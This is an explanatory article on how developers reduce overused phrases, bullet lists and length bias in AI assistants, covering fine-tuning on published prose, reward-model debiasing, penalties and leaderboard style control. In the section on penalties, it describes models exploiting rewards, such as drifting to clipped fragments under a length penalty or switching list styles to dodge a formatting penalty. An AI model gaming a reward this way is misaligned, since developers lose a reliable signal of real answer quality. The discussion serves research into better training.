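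Developers can catch phrases that a model starts to overuse by keeping count while it is in use. In Mozo Quesada and colleagues' method, the model writes a story with placeholders for the characters, then suggests five sets of names. A program picks a set whose names haven't appeared often, fills in the placeholders and updates its counts. This reduced the chance of a shared name to 0.4% without any retraining, but used 3.3 times as many tokens. The method suits names because a program can replace "Elara" with "Nadia" without changing the rest of the sentence, whereas replacing "a rich tapestry" usually means rewriting the sentence.

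### Training on good prose

A developer can train a model on writing that doesn't contain the unwanted phrases instead of training it against them. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with literary fiction and nonfiction. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages and a description of the author's style.

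For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on everything the author had published:

1. They bought the author's books and divided them into passages of 250 to 650 words.
2. GPT-4o described what happened in each passage.
3. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages.

This training teaches the model which words an author chose to express particular content, so phrases the author never used should become less likely. It uses no list of banned phrases and no rejected text.

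Readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are converted from the study's odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Creative writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
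| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

The creative writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, but after fine-tuning they preferred the model's passages. The first column covers three models and 50 authors, while the second covers only GPT-4o and 30 authors, but this difference is unlikely to explain a change as large as 27% to 58%. Unlike the FTPO tests, this one also used human readers.

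Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the creative writers tended to like passages less when Pangram rated them as more likely to be AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for 16.4% of this link, and for almost none of it after fine-tuning. If that is right, clichés were a small part of what the writers disliked in the AI passages, and a method that removes only listed phrases would leave the rest in place.

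Fine-tuning and generating the text cost a median of $81 per author, and fine-tuning on authors with more published work didn't give better results. Copyright is a bigger obstacle. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a model on an author's books to imitate that author shouldn't count as fair use under US law.

Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* again compares prompting with fine-tuning on acclaimed authors, and also examines how writers feel when they learn that they preferred the AI's text. In *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, the company Pageshift Entertainment summarises out-of-copyright novels at several levels of detail, then trains a model to expand a short prompt into plans and then into the original text. The company claims that the model writes less like an assistant and beats GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing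 quality, but no outside test has yet confirmed this. Because most out-of-copyright novels are old, the model may also replace modern clichés with dated phrases.

A general assistant needs different training text from these models, because imitating Han Kang wouldn't help it answer practical questions such as where to keep tomatoes. A developer could apply the same method by collecting good explanations written by people, having a model write the question each one answers, and training on the pairs. There is less of this text than there is fiction, though, and much of the well-organised advice on the web already uses bullet points.

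### What the laboratories say

Companies with leading assistants describe the results of their style training more often than the methods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant uses fewer bullets, and Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 uses less formatting, but neither statement identifies a training method. Both companies control their models' weights, so they could have used FTPO, fine-tuned on selected prose or changed the reward, but outsiders can't tell which.

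The ban on "genuinely" and similar words in Fable 5.1's system prompt suggests that Anthropic's training hasn't reliably removed them.

### Would preference training bring the phrases back?

FTPO changes the model's weights, so the phrases don't return when the developer turns off the sampler or deletes a prompt. They could return if the model goes through more preference training. No published experiment has tested this for FTPO, but the formula for preference training gives a rough idea of how strongly judges would have to favor the phrases to bring them back.

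In the default run of the safeguard test, rejected tokens fell by 3.93 points and accepted ones rose by 1.23, which multiplied the odds of an accepted token against a rejected one by about 174. With $\eta$ at 0.1, this change would be cancelled if answers containing the rejected phrase received 0.52 points more reward than answers without it. That gap arises if judges prefer the answers with the phrase about 63% of the time.

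The raters in Juzek and Ward's study chose the text with more overused words only 52.4% of the time. By the same arithmetic, their preference would undo little of FTPO's effect. GPT-4 Turbo chose answers with affirmative openers in 89% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs, a preference more than strong enough to bring back "Great question!". These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, because real training doesn't reach the formula's solution and the formula applies to whole answers instead of single tokens. They suggest that the training would mostly survive a mild bias but be reversed by a strong one.

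A biased reward model can make a habit common even if it was rare before training. Zhang and colleagues' starting model hardly ever used bold text, but it used bold often after training with such a reward model. A model that still writes "Elara" 3% of the time would give a biased reward model many more chances to reward the name.

The same problem applies to training on good prose. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* compares base models with their finished versions, using the same human-written openings and texts of similar length. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the base models' texts and 98.5% of the finished models'. The base models had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but the later training still gave them a recognisable AI style. A developer who fine-tunes on novels first and then runs the usual training would probably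 get a similar result.

It is therefore safer to train against phrases last, as Paech and colleagues did with finished models from Google, Mistral and Meta. But neither FTPO nor fine-tuning on prose changes the judges or the reward model. When the developer trains its next model with the same reward, that model will probably overuse phrases of its own, and the developer will have to count them, collect new examples and train again.

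## Removing the reward for formatting and length

Developers can change what training rewards instead of correcting the same habits in every new model. Format bias can enter through the instructions to raters, the preference data or the reward model, and training then amplifies it. After release, public leaderboards give developers another reason to favour whatever wins votes. Researchers have proposed corrections for each of these stages.

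### Instructions to raters

The simplest correction is to tell raters what to value. For *ODIN* (2024), an early study of length bias, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Maryland gave eight college students a guideline for comparing answers on four points: fit with the user's intent, clarity and precision, directness and relevance, and efficiency and brevity. The last point gives raters a reason to pick the shorter of two equally informative answers. The researchers used the guideline only to evaluate finished models, so the study doesn't show whether training on such ratings would make an assistant more concise.

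Instructions to raters can also draw attention to layout. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) told raters to "pay close attention to the content and formatting of the responses". Some raters may have thought this meant they should reward good formatting. But the raters also had to write a reason for each choice, which may have made them read the content more carefully.

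Instructions to raters have the same problem as style rules in a specification. Strict instructions would lead raters to penalise useful lists, and flexible ones would leave the decision to the raters' taste, which may have caused the bias.

### The same content in two layouts

A counterfactual pair consists of two answers with the same content that differ in one feature, like the pairs in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Bharadwaj and colleagues used such pairs to measure and then reduce bias for five features: length, lists, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness.

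For lists, the measurement worked as follows:

1. The researchers took 100 one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, the voting site that Zhang and colleagues called LMSYS-Arena.
2. GPT-4o answered each question, and a language model rewrote the answer as a list.
3. A language model then rewrote the list as prose. The researchers compared the list with this new prose version instead of the original answer, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.
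4. Four open reward models scored both versions. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose between them. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

The reward models chose the list in 89.5% of cases, about as often as people did. The models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the list pairs, compared with more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

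However, a low rate of disagreement doesn't mean that the reward models distinguished useful lists from unnecessary ones. If a reward model and a group of people each chose the list in 90% of pairs, for unrelated reasons, they would disagree on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), only slightly more than the observed 15%.

The researchers also looked at 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of the two answers contained a list, the annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. By the arithmetic in the first section, that preference could multiply the odds of a list by about 600 when $\eta$ is 0.1. Some of the preference may reflect better content, because these were ordinary answers and not counterfactual pairs.

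### Training on corrected pairs

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues added new pairs to the reward models' training data. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the feature in question, then had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and left the preferred answer unchanged.

Suppose two answers are both written in prose. The preferred one says unripe tomatoes belong on the counter, and the rejected one says they belong in the fridge. GPT-4o would turn the rejected answer into a bulleted list. The new pair teaches the reward model that bullets don't make up for bad advice. The researchers mixed in more examples from Chatbot Arena so that the training data would still resemble ordinary conversations.

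The table shows how much the fine-tuning changed the reward models' disagreement with people, in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in disagreement |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Agreement with the user | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. But disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The researchers call this an overcorrection, because the original reward models already chose lists about as often as people did.

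The design of the pairs may have contributed. The researchers added lists only to losing answers, so a reward model could learn that lists are bad, when it was meant to learn that they don't matter. A developer could balance the data by adding lists to an equal number of preferred answers. But a reward model that learned to ignore lists would not score a recipe higher for numbering its steps.

A developer also has to know which biases to correct, and *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to look for them automatically. A program generates explanations of a reward model's preferences, and the researchers keep those that seem unrelated to the quality of the answer. They then add each suspicious feature to rejected answers and fine-tune the reward model on the new pairs, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. This could reveal biases nobody thought to test for, though someone still has to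 decide whether a preference for lists is unrelated to quality.

### Checking whether the correction worked

RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests for format bias with answers in three styles, which *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes as short, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown. In the Easy pairs, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in the Hard pairs, the wrong answer is. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on the Easy pairs and badly on the Hard ones.

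*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar test from real votes on Chatbot Arena. It collects pairs in which the user preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much markdown.

Neither test is enough by itself. A reward model that always favoured the shorter, plainer answer, regardless of content, would score 100% on the pairs in *BiasReducer*. On RM-Bench, it would do well on Hard and badly on Easy. Developers should therefore report results for both kinds of pair, since a large gap in either direction indicates a bias.

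### Separate scores for length and quality

Instead of changing the data, a developer can have the reward model calculate two scores and discard one. In *ODIN*, the full reward for an answer $y$ is the sum of a quality score $r_Q$ and a length score $r_L$. The model learns to predict people's choices from the sum, while an additional loss pushes the two scores apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = |\rho(r_Q, \ell)| - \rho(r_L, \ell)$$

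Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer in tokens, and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. A further term makes the two scores use different combinations of the reward model's internal features. When training the assistant, the developer uses only $r_Q$.

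Suppose the bulleted tomato answer scores 0.41 points higher than the prose version, with 0.35 coming from the length score and 0.06 from the quality score (invented figures). With $\eta$ at 0.1, the full reward would multiply the odds of the bulleted answer by about 60, while the quality score alone would multiply them by 1.8.

The researchers tested this on Vicuna-7B, a small and now very old open model, with 22,065 human comparisons. Kendall's rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while the reward model's accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

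ODIN's results for individual pairs of answers are less impressive. When people preferred the shorter answer, the ordinary reward model scored it higher 39.3% of the time and ODIN 45.4%. Combined with the results for the other pairs, these figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher about 73% of the time, compared with 78% for the ordinary model, while people preferred it 66% of the time. ODIN's remaining tendency to score longer answers higher may not show up in the correlation because the correlation covers answers to many questions, whereas training the assistant depends on comparisons between answers to the same one.

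ODIN separates only length from the rest of the reward. A developer could replace length with a count of bullets or bold phrases, but the researchers left other features to future work.

Two studies from 2026 deal with formatting directly and leave the reward model's weights alone. *SteerRM* (2026) starts with the gap between a reward model's scores for the same content in markdown and in plain text:

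$$\Delta = r(\text{markdown}) - r(\text{plain text})$$

One method uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that are easier to interpret. It looks for features that respond to markdown and suppresses them while the reward model scores an answer. The developer doesn't have to retrain anything, but a feature that responds to markdown may also help the reward model recognise a well-organised argument, so suppressing it could also lower the score for good organisation.

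*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also corrects the reward model while it is scoring. It counts the characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers in each answer. The formulaic tomato answer has two exclamation marks and eight bold markers, two for each bold phrase. The method doesn't count bullets, but a list does add line breaks.

### Penalties and how models get around them

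A developer who doesn't want to change the reward model can subtract a penalty from its score. With $\ell$ for the length of the answer and $f$ for the number of formatting marks, the new reward is

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\ell - \gamma f$$

where $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of each penalty. *ODIN* tested the version with length alone.

If the reward model scores the 52-word bulleted answer 0.41 points above the 31-word prose answer, a penalty of 0.02 points per word is just enough to reverse the order, because it takes 1.04 points from the bulleted answer and 0.62 from the prose. But the assistant could also write "Counter until ripe. Fridge if ripe or cut." That answer loses only 0.16 points, 0.46 less than the prose answer. Unless the reward model gives the prose answer at least 0.46 points more for its complete sentences and the reason about flavour, training will favour the fragments.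 A length penalty can therefore encourage the clipped style that Breunig complained about in Claude.

Like a banlist, a penalty on formatting discourages only the patterns it covers. If the penalty counts only hyphens at the start of a line, training will reinforce answers that use numbered lists instead, or lines that open with a label such as "Unripe tomatoes:". A fixed penalty also applies where lists are useful. At 0.1 points per bullet, a recipe with twelve bulleted steps would lose 1.2 points.

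In ODIN's tests, the researchers trained many versions of the assistant and compared the best score from a GPT-4 judge at each average length. The length penalty improved these scores, but ODIN's separate quality score improved them more. The eight students also preferred ODIN's models to models of similar length trained with the ordinary reward and a length penalty, though each of their comparisons used only 60 prompts.

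Two other methods limit how far the assistant can exploit the reward. A developer can raise $\eta$, which keeps the assistant closer to its starting model. In the tests, this prevented answers from growing too long but also reduced how much they improved. A developer can also cap the reward, so that an answer gains nothing by scoring above it. A suitable cap helped, but a very low one interfered with learning.

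### Style control on leaderboards

A leaderboard based on votes can reward formatting even if a developer's own reward model doesn't. Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each one a strength $\beta$. In August 2024, its operators described an adjustment called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). They added four style terms to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4)}}$$

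The four values of $z$ describe how much answer A exceeds answer B in length, headers, lists and bold text. Each starts as the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens therefore count as almost equal (0.02), while answers of 20 and 40 tokens count as very different (0.33). The program then rescales the values so that it can compare the four features.

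The coefficients $\gamma$ show how strongly each feature is associated with winning. The program estimates both the coefficients and the models' strengths from the votes. It can do this because a model's answers vary in style, so the difference in length between the same two models' answers is large in some comparisons and small in others.

LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. In an invented example, model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and A's answers exceed B's by one unit on every feature. A 60% win rate corresponds to a log-odds lead of 0.405. The style terms account for 0.323 of that, leaving 0.082 for the difference in strength. If both models wrote in the same style, A's expected win rate would fall to 52%, and its Elo lead would shrink from 70 points to 14.

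The table shows how the adjustment changed the overall ranks of six models in 2024.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four models tied for sixth place before the adjustment and ranged from 4th to 18th after it. The two models that changed least were ChatGPT-4o-latest, which was first under every method, and Llama, which gained when LMSYS controlled for formatting but lost that gain when it also controlled for length.

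Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, uses a similar method in its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), adjusting rankings for length, markdown and the time an answer takes to load. Together, the three adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Adjusting for markdown alone moved o3 from ninth to fifth, because the version of o3 on the site often returned plain text.

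Style control appears to be the default on the main text leaderboard of Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a decision in August 2025 to make the unadjusted formula the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. This implies that the chat leaderboard already used the adjustment by default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, labels the text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Arena's operators have also tried adjusting for emojis and for how positive or negative an answer sounds, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

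The adjustment reduces what a developer can gain on the leaderboard by adding bullets. Users who like bulleted answers still vote for them, so a reward model trained on those votes without a correction will learn the same preference. This risk also applies to Arena's own reward models. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, they have ranked models since July 2026 based on millions of user preferences.

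Style control can also overcorrect. A longer answer may win because it explains more, and LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis can't separate this from a preference for length. If the answer won because of its explanation, style control would remove some deserved credit from the model's score.

### Rewarding good prose directly

The methods so far remove a reward for something unwanted, but a developer can also try to reward good writing. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses edits to do this. When an editor revises a passage, the two versions form a preference pair, with the revision preferred. This resembles a counterfactual pair because much of the content stays the same and the changes show what the editor thought was wrong.

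The resulting reward models reached 74% accuracy on the study's own benchmark of writing quality, well above existing methods. Nine professional writers took part in a separate check. According to the study, the method reduces a model's stock habits, but the output is "no where near expert quality writing". Editors often disagree about quality, so a reward model trained on one group's edits would also teach the assistant that group's preferences.

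Rubric-based training instead has a model judge check each answer against written criteria, and the share of criteria the answer meets becomes its reward. A rubric for the tomato question might require the answer to say that unripe tomatoes belong on the counter, explain why, and avoid a list. The prose answer meets all three criteria, and the bulleted one meets only the first. The clipped answer that scored well under the length penalty meets two, because it leaves out the reason.

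A rubric can treat recipes and explanations differently, which a fixed penalty can't. But writing criteria for every question takes work, and the judge has to apply them correctly. A program can check for a list, but a criterion like "reads naturally" would depend on the judge's taste. GPT-5 was a poor judge of slop in Shaib and colleagues' tests, so a rubric with many such criteria could reward the wrong things.

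### Do people want lists?

All these methods depend on the disputed assumption that the preference for lists is an error and should be removed from the reward. If lists help people who skim, removing that preference would make assistants less useful.

The best evidence that people want lists comes from Bharadwaj and colleagues. In their study, people chose the list about as often as the reward models did. Both answers in each pair had the same content, so better information can't explain the preference. Scale AI's users also favoured formatted answers, and OpenAI's Model Spec cites easier scanning as the reason to use bullets.

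But the questions in the experiment were short and direct. The researchers' example asks for the health benefits of exercise, and the answer is a set of separate items, which suits a list. The raters hadn't asked the questions, didn't need to use the answers, and were expected to spend only three or four minutes on the study. Their choices show which version looks better in a quick comparison.

Lists get much less support in ordinary votes. In LMSYS's analysis, the coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the formula included length as well as formatting. At 0.031, a one-unit increase in lists raises an even chance of winning to only 50.8%. Much of the apparent preference for lists may therefore be a preference for longer answers, as in Zilinskas and colleagues' data.

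An association between a feature and users' votes doesn't prove that the feature helps them. Scale AI found that users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suggests that people may associate a wait with more careful thought. That preference isn't a reason to make assistants slower. Bullets could likewise win votes by making an answer look organised, whether or not they make it easier to use.

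Votes can't settle the question because they show which answer people prefer when they see two side by side. A reading test would give each person only one version. The researcher could measure how long people take to find out whether cut tomatoes go in the fridge, then ask why unripe ones don't, and repeat both questions a day later. Lists might well be faster for the first question and worse for the second, since the bulleted answer leaves out the reason.

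Until there are such results for assistants' answers, the evidence best supports a reward that depends on the question. People seem to like lists when the answer is a set of separate items. That doesn't justify rewarding bullets in an explanation or penalising them in a recipe.

### Judging changes to the reward by the three questions

Training an assistant with a corrected reward changes its weights, so the effect doesn't depend on a prompt or sampler that could later be removed. But some corrections, such as the one in *SteerRM*, apply only while the reward model is scoring, and the reward model will favour markdown again if the developer leaves the correction out of the next training run. A corrected reward also doesn't erase habits from earlier training.

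When a correction covers only a few features, the reward model is likely to favor others instead. OffsetBias, for example, favored lists more strongly after correction for other biases. A developer who corrects for bullets should therefore also test the new reward model for bold text, headers and length, then measure the same features in the assistant's answers.

Only these tools can stop training from rewarding the habit, but none of the tests above shows that they do so completely. ODIN still favoured longer answers, and the corrected pairs for lists moved the reward models further from people's choices. Most of the experiments also tested only the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, didn't train an assistant to see whether it would write fewer lists.

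None of the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google style documents discussed earlier describes using counterfactual pairs, a separate format score or a format penalty to train a deployed assistant. Style control is in public use, but it is used to adjust model rankings, not to train models.
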